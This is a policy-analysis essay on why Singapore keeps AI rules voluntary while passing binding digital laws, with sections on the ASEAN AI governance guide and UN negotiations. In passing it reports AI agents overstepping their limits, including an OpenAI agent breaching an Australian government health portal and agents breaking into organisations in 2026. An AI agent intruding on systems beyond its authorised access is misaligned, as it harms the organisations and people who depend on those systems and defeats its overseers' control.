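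Singapore's AI Safety Institute is the body most likely to examine such risks. It evaluates AI models for safety risks and is building its ability to test advanced ones, working with foreign partners and independent testers. Its *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment and ways of controlling highly capable systems among its research priorities. However, developers have no duty to solve these research problems before releasing a model.

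Lim How Khang sees a structural gap in Singapore's oversight of AI. Sector regulators can supervise AI once a bank or clinic uses it. But if a foreign model has a basic flaw, or an attacker abroad uses one against Singapore, there may be no local company to hold responsible and no obvious regulator. Cyber-security agencies or future legislation would then have to address the problem.

### Why the government prefers guidance

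Ministers say they regulate AI lightly partly because it changes quickly. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, told a Davos panel in 2025 that a "very light touch" in regulation kept Singapore flexible as the technology evolved. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, which may be out of date within a year, but a weaker one against simple duties. For example, a rule that a developer must tell a government when its AI has broken into that government's computers would probably remain useful as the technology changes.

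Singapore's size matters too because, as Lim How Khang points out, a small, open economy cannot use its own statutes to change how companies build frontier models. Singapore also depends on those companies. After the United States barred foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, an MP asked how Singapore would secure access in future. MDDI (2026) answered that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier AI, and that Singapore should be realistic. Singapore therefore has reason to avoid rules that might give developers further grounds to exclude it.

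Singapore also competes for investment. Teo said in November that about 6,000 American companies were in Singapore and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently announced new activities there, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. But she attributed Singapore's appeal partly to its readiness to investigate companies that break its laws. If reliable enforcement attracts AI companies, a clear legal duty might not drive them away.

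The reason closest to Wong's approach abroad is that governments should learn before they legislate. In its July answer, MDDI said that sector guidelines may not require compliance at first but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. There is some evidence of this in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on AI guidelines in November 2025, and the final version takes effect in October 2027, according to WongPartnership's *MAS Guidelines On AI Risk Management For Financial Institutions To Take Effect* (2026). The government is also testing AI agents in its own agencies.

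Teo (2025), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*, listed scams, misinformation and online harms among the areas where governments had faced consequences for not acting early enough. She hoped to avoid the same mistakes with agentic AI.

Manoj Harjani made a related criticism in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). He thought that debates on AI governance focused on unintended harms such as bias and paid too little attention to deliberate misuse and attacks on AI systems. He also wrote that Singapore had "assiduously avoided" the debate about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and he doubted that focusing on present problems would be enough.

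AI Verify's technical tests support his first point, since they can detect harms such as an unfair loan model. Moonshot's adversarial tests are a partial answer. His point about superintelligence is less convincing now, because by October 2026 Teo was discussing extinction-level risks in Parliament. But ministers were still relying on developers' cooperation to deal with those risks, so his doubt about the method still applies.

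Better evidence on results would help settle the argument, but there seems to be little. The Foundation names companies it consulted, such as DBS Bank, Google and Singapore Airlines, and publishes a list of its members, but neither list shows how many companies have completed an AI Verify report or changed a product because of one. Allen and colleagues considered it too early to judge whether the strategy had succeeded. Even good uptake figures would be hard to interpret, because careful companies are the most likely to volunteer for testing.

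### What Teo said in September and October 2026

Teo wrote on LinkedIn on 17 September that passengers and crew board a plane because thousands of standards and regulations cover the aircraft, the airports and the airspace, according to The Straits Times. Her comparison with civil aviation suggests she thinks Singapore's voluntary approach to AI may lead to similar standards and regulations.

Many of those aviation rules are compulsory. Airlines must have their aircraft certified, whereas Singaporean companies can choose not to use any of the AI tools Teo went on to list. Her comparison therefore implies a much stronger system than the one Singapore has built, although she gave no date for it and said that safeguards needed more research and testing. The Independent Singapore's *Amid global calls for AI slowdown, Minister Josephine Teo shares her take* quoted a reader who objected that an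 aeroplane does not rewrite its own operating logic. The objection is a fair warning about one-off certification, since a test of today's model may be of little use in judging an updated one.

On 2 October, she wrote that frontier AI companies' safeguards were "important, but insufficient". Malicious users could turn to models that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, and an agent could do harm without anyone intending it.

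Four days later, she gave Parliament a long written reply. Members had asked whether AI agents had attacked public agencies, whether frontier developers had to report cyber incidents promptly, how well the AI Safety Institute could test models, and whether existing reporting rules covered serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies* and CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* give the fullest accounts of her answers.

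No agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised AI agent. Before the government uses an agent, it considers which data and systems the agent can reach, what it may do, how serious a mistake could be and whether it could be corrected. Officials assume that malicious actors will use AI to do harm more cheaply and quickly. The Cyber Security Agency has tightened its requirements for operators of critical infrastructure and shares intelligence with them about active threats.

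Teo said organisations should keep reporting cyber incidents involving AI through existing channels. The government was looking at how to use those channels better and whether it needed others. Tan Kiat How, a junior minister in her ministry, added the next day that data-protection law already requires companies to report leaks affecting 500 or more people. An AI agent that breaks into a system without exposing personal data might not trigger that duty.

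She said that the government asks developers of frontier models for information and access "where appropriate" but does not require either. In her view, access alone would not necessarily give a complete picture of the risks, and a rigid requirement "could even be counter-productive" if developers responded by sharing less. She preferred to build close working relationships with them.

She was more willing to consider firm measures for the use of AI in essential services and other high-risk settings. The government was studying more rigorous testing, independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work, tighter controls on deployment and stronger regulatory oversight. Independently verifiable evidence would be a real change from AI Verify, where a company can fill in its own checklist. But studying these measures does not commit the government to adopting them.

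Teo also said that Singapore neither dismisses "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks nor assumes they will happen. It would watch the evidence, build its technical skills and work with other countries on severe risks.

### Does this conflict with the Call for Control?

Wong signed the Call, which includes a demand for mandatory testing and access for evaluators, two weeks before Teo's reply. The Call is not binding, so Singapore broke no promise by leaving access voluntary. It is less clear whether Teo's reasons are compatible with the Call.

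Her worry about cooperation makes sense for a small country acting alone. If only Singapore demanded access, a developer could delay its products there and lose little, while Singapore might lose both the products and the information. A developer would lose far more by refusing the United States, or thirty governments together. Singapore can therefore support a shared duty that it would be unwise to impose alone. A state without frontier developers has good reason to ask the states that have them to act, since those states have much more power over the companies.

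Her other reason, that access gives an incomplete picture, doesn't depend on size. If that's true, it applies to Washington as much as to Singapore. It would justify asking for more, such as the developer's own test results and safety records, but it wouldn't justify leaving access optional in a treaty.

Voluntary cooperation also had a poor record that autumn. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a government health portal. On the day of Teo's reply, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they favoured a legal duty to disclose such breaches, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*. Their support doesn't refute Teo, because reporting a breach is less intrusive than handing over a model, but it makes it harder to argue that a reporting law would drive the companies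 away.

A week later, K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, met the major companies and asked for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* reports that he told reporters the companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation", and that talks were continuing. He also argued for controlling who can use the most powerful tools, as governments do with weapons. Singapore evidently wants more from developers than it has so far been willing to require by law.

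Signing the Call also put little burden on Singapore, because mandatory testing of frontier models would apply almost entirely to companies based elsewhere. Singapore's willingness to bind its own banks, hospitals and public agencies would be a better guide to what it would accept in a treaty. The measures Teo is studying would apply to organisations like these.

### Who made the domestic rules soft?

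None of these frameworks or tools is binding. AI Verify is fairly precise about the evidence a company should keep but doesn't require any particular result. The Model Frameworks leave more to judgement. Companies check themselves or hire someone else to check them, and the AI Safety Institute relies on developers' cooperation to see anything they haven't released.

No foreign government had a veto over Singapore's AI frameworks. Singapore consulted large companies on AI Verify, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and they may well have preferred voluntary tests. But the ruling party has long dominated Parliament and could have passed a law over their objections. Keeping the frameworks voluntary was therefore largely the government's own choice, which is evidence that Singapore favours voluntary rules.

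Singapore would not necessarily make a treaty voluntary too. A duty that applied in every major economy would give companies less reason to avoid Singapore than a domestic one would, and it would give a small state influence that its own statutes can't. AI would still be changing quickly, and Singapore would still want to learn before regulating, so a Singaporean drafter might agree fairly early to a binding duty to test or report but leave out detailed requirements until governments had tried them.

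## Where Singapore does impose binding digital law

On 7 October 2026, the day after Teo warned that forcing AI developers to give access could backfire, Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill. It requires large data centres and cloud providers to hold licences, prepare for breakdowns and report serious ones. All MPs supported it, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*.

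It was not Singapore's first binding law for digital businesses, so the country's voluntary approach to AI can't come from a general dislike of regulating technology companies. The five laws below deal with very different problems. POFMA stands for Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act (2018) | Owning a computer system that an essential service depends on | Secure it and report incidents | Commissioner of Cybersecurity | Fines and prison |
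| POFMA (2019) | A false statement of fact online, if a minister thinks action is in the public interest | Publish a correction, or remove the statement | Ministers, with IMDA's help | Fines and prison |
| Election deepfake ban (2024) | A realistic digital fake of a candidate during an election | Don't publish it; take it down if ordered | The official who runs the election | Fines and prison |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | A complaint by a victim of online abuse | Obey orders, such as one to remove the material | Online Safety Commission | Criminal penalties for ignoring an order |
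| Digital Infrastructure Bill (2026) | Running a large data centre or major cloud service | Hold a licence, meet standards, report disruptions | IMDA | For most breaches, up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher |

POFMA gives ministers wide discretion. Suppose a post falsely claims that a bank has run out of cash. A minister can order the author to publish a correction, or order a social media company to show one to its users, without going to court first. The author can challenge the order in court only afterwards.

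Generative AI makes it easy to create realistic fakes of candidates saying or doing things they never said or did. The election law bans publishing such fakes between the calling of an election and the close of polls. The ban applies to people who publish or share a fake, but not to the company whose software made it.

The online safety law is the newest of the five in operation. Most of it came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development and Information issued Online Safety (Relief and Accountability)* (2026), and it covers app stores, messaging services and sites where users post material.

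The Cybersecurity Act covers 11 sectors, including water, health care and banking. ZDNET's *Singapore updates cybersecurity law to expand regulatory oversight* reported that Parliament wrote the Act for physical computer systems and had to amend it in 2024 because so many organisations had moved to the cloud. So the government's fear that AI rules would quickly become outdated has some basis, but the duties on essential services stayed in force while Parliament updated the Act.

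### How the Digital Infrastructure Bill works

The Bill creates two licences, and IMDA will run both. A data centre needs a data centre licence if its critical IT load, the most power the building can supply to its computing equipment, is at least 3 megawatts. That is roughly what a major suburban mall uses, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. A few facilities, such as government ones, are exempt. Licence holders must meet energy-efficiency standards.

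A separate licence covers security and reliability. Data centres of at least 10 megawatts need it if they serve outside customers. So do cloud providers that have earned an average of at least S$100 million (about US$78 million) a year from users in Singapore over the past three years.

Under the definitions in Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as the government introduced it on 8 September, different businesses would face quite different duties:

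- A company that rents out space in a 12-megawatt building to banks needs both licences.
- A foreign company that rents out computing power from abroad, and earns S$150 million a year from it in Singapore, needs only the security licence.
- A company that sells access to finished software, such as a chatbot, needs neither, unless it also runs a large data centre in Singapore.
- An AI developer that used its own 20-megawatt data centre in Singapore only to train models would need the data centre licence. Its duties under the Bill would concern energy and water, not the safety of the models.

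Holders of the security licence must protect their services against attack and physical damage, reduce the risk of interruptions and plan how to recover from them. They must also notify IMDA of cyber incidents and disruptions. The Bill leaves most of the detail for later, with phrases such as "as may be prescribed". IMDA can add codes of practice, which are not legislation, but licensees must follow them unless IMDA grants a waiver. The Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *大型数码基础设施拟纳入执照监管 提高安全韧性* that the law should take effect in 2027 and that the detailed requirements should appear that year.

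This resembles a framework convention with later protocols, except that a state can refuse to join a protocol, while a licensee must follow IMDA's detailed rules or leave the business.

Under the turnover rule, a licensee with S$400 million in annual turnover in Singapore could face a penalty of up to S$40 million. IMDA can also suspend or revoke the licence. Operating without a licence is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction.

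The longest prison terms, of up to ten years, are for disobeying emergency orders without a reasonable excuse. If a threat to a major service seriously endangers national security, the economy or public safety, the minister can order any person or organisation to help counter it. This wording would probably let the minister give such an order to an AI company whose agent was attacking a cloud provider in Singapore, though the order would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff there.

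IMDA can also order an audit by an auditor it has approved or appointed, which is a much stronger check than self-testing with AI Verify.

The Bill covers foreign companies. The Straits Times named Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as operators of the size it covers. To get either licence, a company must have a registered office or permanent place of business in Singapore and normally an officer who is a citizen or resident. Similar conditions could help close the gap that Lim How Khang saw in Singapore's oversight of foreign AI developers, at least for those that earn enough in Singapore to want to stay.

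### From guidelines to a licence

Before the Bill, IMDA had published advisory guidelines on keeping data centres and cloud services secure and running, and had worked with industry on energy-efficiency standards. In its *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), MDDI credited these efforts with some improvement but concluded that "voluntary measures alone cannot ensure consistent sustainability outcomes". Singapore's ministers have not yet been as blunt about their AI frameworks.

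In October 2023, a cooling fault at one data centre disrupted banks for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions to fail, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). The government cited that outage when it announced its plan for a law in March 2024, as The Business Times' *Singapore to tackle resilience, security risks with new law* reported. The junior minister Tan Kiat How told Parliament in October 2026 that Singapore should plan ahead instead of waiting for serious disruptions. That fairly describes the Bill's approach to energy and land, but its approach to reliability came after serious disruptions had already happened.

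Companies influenced the details more than the principle. The ministry received 25 responses to its consultation. It promised to accept existing industry audits where possible, and agreed not to impose efficiency rules at first on equipment owned by a data centre's customers. It kept the rule that data centre operators must report when someone acquires a 5 per cent stake, although several respondents wanted a higher threshold.

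Several MPs asked whether the new rules would send investment to other countries. Tan replied that clear and proportionate regulation was compatible with competitiveness, and that a recent call to build data centres had drawn more than 20 applications, CNA reported. The government evidently doesn't accept that binding rules always drive technology companies away.

Singapore has more bargaining power over data centre operators than over AI developers, from whom it seeks access to frontier models. It has little land and electricity to spare, and the government decides which operators get new capacity. The Bill also lets the government enforce the economic promises that operators make to win that capacity.

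### When does Singapore legislate?

These cases suggest that Singapore legislates when a harm is identifiable, local and within reach of its courts, and holds back when the technology is new and its developers are abroad. The data centre outages fit this pattern because officials could count the failed payments and knew which building had caused them. The online safety law fits too, because it starts with a victim and a particular piece of abusive material. By contrast, the most serious harms from frontier AI are still mostly possibilities, and the companies developing it are mainly American and Chinese.

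The election law fits less well. Realistic AI fakes were still fairly new in 2024, and Parliament banned them before the 2025 general election without waiting to see how they would affect one. POFMA and the Digital Infrastructure Bill both apply to foreign companies, so a foreign headquarters doesn't stop Singapore from legislating either.

Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary even for its own hospitals and banks, which are as local as any data centre. This is the strongest objection to the explanation that the developers' location is the main obstacle to binding rules, because Singapore could have put binding duties on the organisations that use the agents.

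A better explanation may be that Singapore legislates once officials can describe precisely what they want to forbid or protect. They can define a fake video of a candidate or a 10-megawatt data centre, but a safe AI agent is much harder to define while testing standards are still developing. Bargaining power probably matters as well. Five laws are too few to separate these causes, and a harm often looks easier to define after a government has legislated against it.

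AI incidents offer a clearer test of the explanation based on identifiable harm. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's records is a specific local event, and Singapore can easily require the hospital to report it. Financial institutions must already report certain system malfunctions and security incidents, and a health information law will add similar duties, according to CMS's *Singapore’s proposed Digital Infrastructure Act*. The Digital Infrastructure Bill will extend reporting to disruptions that leak no personal data. Teo is considering whether these channels are enough for AI. If she finds a gap and still leaves reporting voluntary, that explanation will look much weaker.

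### Do laws that protect the state tell us anything about AI developers?

A sceptic could reply that these laws mostly protect the government's authority or the country's infrastructure. POFMA lets a minister decide what is false before any judge reviews it. Janil Puthucheary, a junior minister, told Parliament in the debate on the *Cybersecurity (Amendment) Bill* that disrupting the systems covered by the Cybersecurity Act could affect Singapore's national security and survival. A government can want strong powers for such purposes without wanting to limit what AI companies build.

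The objection is right that the evidence is limited, since none of the five laws requires a developer to test a model before release or prevents it from training a more powerful one. But its account of the motives behind the laws is less convincing. The online safety law mainly protects private people from abuse, and data centres must meet energy standards whether or not the country is under attack. Protecting the state could also be a reason to regulate frontier AI. A government that requires a cloud provider to report an attack might well want the same from a developer whose agent carried one out.

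A bigger problem is that these laws give power to Singapore's ministers and regulators, whereas a treaty would put duties on the government. The Digital Infrastructure Bill exempts the government's own data centres from the data centre licence and its energy rules. Singapore may be comfortable inspecting Amazon's data centres but much less comfortable letting foreign inspectors into its own. A treaty that required each government to regulate its companies would be closer to these laws than one that let an international body inspect governments.

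### From Singapore's laws to treaty clauses

All five laws are binding, but their precision varies. The election ban describes the forbidden material fairly exactly, POFMA leaves ministers to judge the public interest, and the Digital Infrastructure Bill leaves its technical standards to later rules. Singaporean officials check compliance and courts can punish offences, but none of these laws gives enforcement powers to an international body. The government proposed all five and had the votes to pass them. Companies may have softened some details, but no foreign state could veto the laws.

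That makes some treaty duties easier to imagine in a Singaporean draft. A duty to keep a register of large data centres would need little new law at home, since IMDA will already license those above 3 megawatts. The register alone would be of limited use for AI safety, because a building's power supply doesn't show which models a company trains there. Drafters would have to add a duty to report large training runs, which Singapore's Bill doesn't include.

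Compulsory incident reporting would be more familiar to Singapore, which already requires many organisations at home to report failures. Wong's pilot is voluntary, but a Singaporean drafter could make it binding without abandoning any domestic principle. Other governments would still have to agree on which incidents count and how quickly a state must report them.

A treaty could also require states to outlaw specific misuses of AI, such as attacking a power grid. This would resemble the election ban, which punishes a particular use of the technology without restricting its development.

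Singapore's licences are a partial precedent for requiring tests before release, because a company must satisfy IMDA before it may run a large data centre. A similar rule for frontier models would need an agreed test and someone with the power to refuse permission. Singapore has accepted both ideas for data centres and cloud services, but for AI models it still relies on developers' cooperation. None of the five laws sets anything like a general limit on how capable a model may become, and Singapore is unlikely to propose one because Balakrishnan opposes slowing AI down.

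## The ASEAN guide, a regional text built on Singapore's model

Singapore's Parliament could pass its digital laws without asking any other country, but the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) decides by consensus, so Singapore needs every other member to agree there. In February 2024, ASEAN's then ten members endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, a handbook of good practice for companies with some advice for governments. The guide covers only "traditional" AI, such as systems that make predictions or recommendations, and excludes military uses (ASEAN, 2024).

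Singapore led work on the Guide, so if its domestic approach to AI carries over into texts it drafts with other governments, this should be easiest to see there.

### Singapore's part in the drafting

IMDA, the agency behind Singapore's own AI frameworks, started the project in August 2022. Potkin and Wongcha-um report in *Southeast Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* that ASEAN ministers agreed in February 2023 that the region needed an AI guide. China Daily reported that Singapore was leading the discussions and would chair the 2024 meeting of ASEAN's digital ministers. The ministers endorsed the Guide at that meeting, in Singapore, on 2 February.

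IMDA made the claim that Singapore "led the development" of the Guide in its entry for an international prize, published as ITU's *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. A prize entrant has reason to play up its role, and the Guide credits all the member states. But much of the Guide's wording comes from Singapore, which supports IMDA's account.

The prize entry also lists the main contributors, including the other ASEAN members, the United States, China and the European Union, along with companies such as Salesforce, EY and the Indonesian ride-hailing firm Gojek. It names several business lobbies but no trade union or consumer group. The three public bodies it names separately are all Singaporean.

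Meta, IBM and Google received a confidential draft of the guide, according to Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023). Reuters, which had seen the draft, reported that it was voluntary, included a request that companies consider cultural differences, and named no category of unacceptable AI. The final version shares all three features. An IBM executive was pleased that the draft fitted well with voluntary American guidelines.

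The European Union had wanted something stricter. In 2023 it sent officials to at least ten Asian countries to promote its planned AI law, including duties to disclose AI-generated content, but the response was lukewarm, according to Reuters' *EU wants AI Act be global benchmark, Asian countries are not convinced*. The European Commission told Reuters that it wanted similar principles but was not seeking full harmonisation of laws.

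### What came from the Model Framework

ASEAN's Guide is based on the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), and has the same four parts in the same order. IMDA holds the role of PDPC by law.

| Part | Singapore's Model Framework | ASEAN Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Clear roles, trained staff, support from top management | The same, with more on ethics boards and how to refer risky projects upwards |
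| Human involvement in decisions | A grid of how likely and how severe a harm is; three degrees of human control | The same grid and degrees, plus three risk tiers |
| Operations management | Test models on unexpected inputs, retune them, keep records for auditors | Similar practices, arranged by stage from planning to monitoring |
| Communication with stakeholders | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; let them give feedback and ask for a review | The same, plus help for employees whose jobs change |

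The parts have the same titles in both texts, and the short descriptions under them are almost identical. Both texts describe the part on human involvement as a method to aid "organisations in setting its risk appetite", with the same grammatical error. PDPC had renamed two of the four parts when it revised its framework in 2020, and the Guide uses the new names.

The overlap extends to details. Both texts advise companies to consider whether a harm is reversible and whether human control is practical, and cite high-speed trading and driverless vehicles as cases where human control may be impractical. Both call it "reasonable to provide an opportunity" for a person to review an automated decision that seriously affects someone. The Guide acknowledges that it adapted its risk questionnaire from a Singaporean one. Three of its six case studies come from Singapore, including two from the government,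 and it recommends AI Verify to companies.

The Guide also adds a good deal to Singapore's model. The Model Framework rests on two principles: AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric. The Guide has seven, including separate ones for security and safety, privacy, accountability and robustness. PDPC had left AI's effects on employment for separate study. The Guide encourages companies to assess those effects, though it refers companies to another Singaporean publication for advice. It also draws on policies from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, and on texts from the OECD, UNESCO and the European Union.

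The ASEAN Guide omits some of Singapore's text. PDPC gives six factors for deciding whether customers may opt out of an AI service, and the Guide keeps five, dropping the cost of the alternatives. A more important omission is the Model Framework's annex on algorithm audits, which explains how a regulator investigating a company can seek to learn how its algorithm actually works. The Guide still encourages companies to keep their systems ready for audit. ASEAN may have left the annex out because it has no AI regulator of its own.

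Regional negotiation did not obviously weaken Singapore's wording. PDPC "encouraged" companies to set up feedback channels, while ASEAN's text uses "should". The Guide also recommends full human control where harm is both likely and severe, a choice that the Model Framework leaves to the company. But governments can easily accept firmer wording in a document that nobody has to follow.

### How strong the Guide is

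The Guide's conclusion recommends that member states and companies apply it "on voluntary basis" and states that it does not change their legal rights or duties. Governments that endorsed it in 2024 did not promise to follow it.

The ASEAN guide gives fairly detailed advice on recording where data came from, but its risk tiers are hard to use. An AI system is high-risk if the possible harm is severe, likely or both, and minimal-risk if it is neither. Taken literally, these definitions cover every combination of severity and likelihood, leaving none for the medium-risk tier. Medium risk is presumably meant to cover cases in between, but the guide gives no numbers or thresholds. It also lets the meaning of "harm" vary from sector to sector.

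Suppose a hospital in Manila wants to use AI to predict heart attacks. Under the Guide, its staff would estimate how likely and how serious a wrong prediction would be, decide how much control doctors should keep, and fill in the questionnaire. Many of the questions come with suggestions that begin "consider whether". The hospital would keep the completed form and not have to send it to any outside body.

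The Guide proposes an ASEAN working group on AI governance, with representatives from each member. The group would develop regional tools, advise governments and suggest updates. It would have no power to inspect a company or to find that a member had failed to comply. In this respect it resembles a forum for further talks, which Abbott and colleagues place at the weak end of their scale of delegation.

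### The 2025 expansion

ASEAN's digital ministers issued an expanded guide on generative AI at their next meeting, on 16–17 January 2025. It supplements the original, according to Global Compliance News. The 2024 text already listed six risks of generative AI, including deepfakes, leaks of confidential information and convincing mistakes.

The new text again follows Singapore. The last two policy areas in ASEAN (2025) are research on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and AI for the public good. Singapore's generative AI framework, published the year before, ends with the same two areas.

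The expansion also adds a section on frontier and systemic risks. The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* links these risks to the long-term development of advanced models and says the technology was not yet widespread in the region. The section's title ends with "for Future Consideration". Deferring these risks was perhaps reasonable in January 2025 for countries with no frontier developers. It looks less reasonable after AI agents broke into organisations around the world in 2026, because a country can be attacked by a model it has neither built nor adopted.

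### Would ASEAN have chosen a voluntary text anyway?

The copied passages are good evidence that Singapore shaped the Guide's content, but they don't show that Singapore made it voluntary. Any other member could have blocked a binding text, so the Guide might have been voluntary no matter who drafted it.

The members' known views at the time support this explanation. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the European Union was regulating before anyone fully understood AI's harms and benefits. Reuters had earlier reported, in a story on the European lobbying, that officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty rules would stifle innovation. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, found that the members had generally made slow progress on regulating AI (RSIS, 2023). None of these accounts mentions a government asking for binding regional rules.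 However, the officials were anonymous, and the positions of most of the ten governments are unknown.

Some ASEAN agreements are binding, although Reuters also wrote that all ASEAN policies are voluntary. The members signed a binding agreement on electronic commerce in 2019. In 2023, while the Guide was still a draft, they began negotiating the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which they intended to be legally binding. In October 2025 they announced that they had settled most of its substance. So the same governments were willing to accept legal duties on digital trade while choosing voluntary guidance on AI.

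The difference probably has more to do with the subject than with who drafted the text. A trade agreement gives each member something in return for its promises, such as easier access to its neighbours' customers. A country that agreed to regulate AI in its hospitals would gain much less from its neighbours doing the same. Many members also already had laws that a digital trade agreement could build on, but in 2023 they had little AI law.

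Who chairs the talks doesn't predict whether the text will be binding either. Thailand chaired both the ministers' meeting that issued the voluntary expansion of the guide and the committee that negotiated the binding digital agreement. Since the expansion also drew on a Singaporean framework, it is only weak evidence of what ASEAN would write without Singapore.

Vietnam adopted binding rules at home less than two years after endorsing the voluntary Guide for the region. Its National Assembly passed an AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, much as the Guide does, but companies must get a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before putting it into use.

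This means that at least one member might now accept more than the Guide contains. It doesn't prove that Vietnam would have accepted a binding regional text in 2024, because its views may have changed since then, and a government can want strict rules that it writes itself without wanting its neighbours to have a say in them.

Singapore's first draft would be better evidence than the one Reuters saw in October 2023. That later draft can't settle the question, because the project was by then more than a year old and the members had had time to change the text.

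### Does the region need binding rules?

Experts quoted by China Daily in 2023 thought Southeast Asia badly needed AI regulation but warned against a single approach for the whole region. The argument for legal duties is that companies can ignore the Guide. For example, the Guide suggests that a bank offer a review if its faulty AI rejects someone's loan application. If the bank refuses, the applicant can do nothing unless the country has a law that covers the case.

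Defenders of the Guide reply that ASEAN's members are too different for common rules. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* partly attributes the Guide's light touch to differences in members' digital readiness, systems of government and institutional capacity. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs also thought that guidance struck a healthy balance in a diverse region with many markets at an early stage. Both have an interest, since the Council represents American companies and contributed to the Guide, and the firm advises businesses.

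The members' political differences are a serious obstacle to some rules. Analysts told the German broadcaster DW that ASEAN governments struggle to find common ground on harmful AI-generated content. Thailand, for example, has laws against criticising its monarchy, so a regional duty to remove illegal deepfakes would cover different content there than in the Philippines. These differences matter much less for a duty to report that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers.

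The argument from capacity is weaker. ASEAN's trade agreements have given its less developed members, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam, more time to cut tariffs, and an AI agreement could stagger its deadlines in the same way. Vietnam, one of those four, now has a binding AI law. IMDA argued in its prize entry that a regional framework would help members without AI policies write their own rules. A binding text could do the same, provided richer members paid for some of the training and testing.

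### Singapore's chairmanship in 2027

Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027. In 2024 it chaired only the digital ministers' meeting, while Laos chaired ASEAN. The ASEAN chair hosts the leaders' summits and has considerable influence over their agenda, so Singapore could raise an AI agreement at a summit without waiting for the UN.

Another edition of the Guide, or a voluntary regional version of Wong's incident-reporting pilot, would continue ASEAN's voluntary approach. A proposal to negotiate binding duties, even narrow ones, would be a real change. Singapore might, for instance, propose a rule requiring each government to warn its neighbours within a fixed number of days when an AI agent attacks systems across a border. Giving the working group power to check whether members had complied would be a bigger step, since neither the Guide nor its expansion relies on outside checks.

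Such a proposal would be evidence about Singapore even if another member blocked it. It would be just as informative if Vietnam or another member asked for binding rules and Singapore, as chair, returned the talks to guidance.

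## UN texts agreed under Singaporean chairs, from voluntary cyber norms to binding sea law

Singaporean diplomats have chaired large UN negotiations on both binding and non-binding texts. Burhan Gafoor chaired a working group on cyber-security from 2021 to 2025 that produced no binding rules. Rena Lee presided over the conference that agreed the High Seas Treaty in 2023, and Tommy Koh presided over the final stage of the conference that adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. Both treaties are binding, as is the Singapore Convention on Mediation, which also had a Singaporean chair.

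All the chairs were Singaporean, so nationality alone can't explain why the texts differ. It may still have made each text somewhat stronger or weaker, and the evidence for that is in the drafts and in other governments' requests.

### A cyber group without orders to write a treaty

The General Assembly set up Gafoor's group in December 2020 and opened it to all UN members. According to its final report, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), the group was to develop "rules, norms and principles of responsible behaviour" for states, study how international law applies in cyberspace and set up a regular forum for further talks. It could write additional rules if necessary, but the Assembly did not instruct it to write a treaty. It had to work by consensus, so any government could block the final report.

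States already had 11 voluntary norms from earlier UN talks. One is that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for cyber operations that break international law. Another is that it should respond to appropriate requests for help when an attack hits another country's critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The norms do not change states' legal duties, and no body is assigned to check whether governments follow them.

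Russia wanted a binding convention and circulated an outline of one in 2023. The United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) records that Russia and ten other governments, including China, Iran and Cuba, complained that the final report paid too little attention to new norms and binding obligations. Western governments replied that international law already covered cyberspace. They preferred a programme of action, a French proposal for a permanent UN forum that would help countries carry out existing norms.

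A binding treaty would not necessarily have strengthened the law. In its closing statement, Russia called the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing international law to cyberspace unacceptable. A treaty reflecting that view might have created new duties while helping governments dispute their old ones. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* therefore counts avoiding treaty talks as a gain. The earlier worked example uses a single scale of strength, which doesn't fit this dispute well because both sides wanted firmer law, one through a new treaty and the other through existing law.

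The argument nearly blocked the group's 2023 report. Gafoor suspended the meeting to look for a way forward, according to the Stimson Center's *Discord and Diplomacy*, before the states agreed.

### What Gafoor did with the contested passages

Gafoor revised the Zero Draft, the first version of the final report, three times, twice during the last week of talks in July 2025. The talks could not run past Friday evening because of the UN's budget problems, and delegates had asked for a shorter text, so he cut the second revision from 45 pages to 28, Digital Watch reported.

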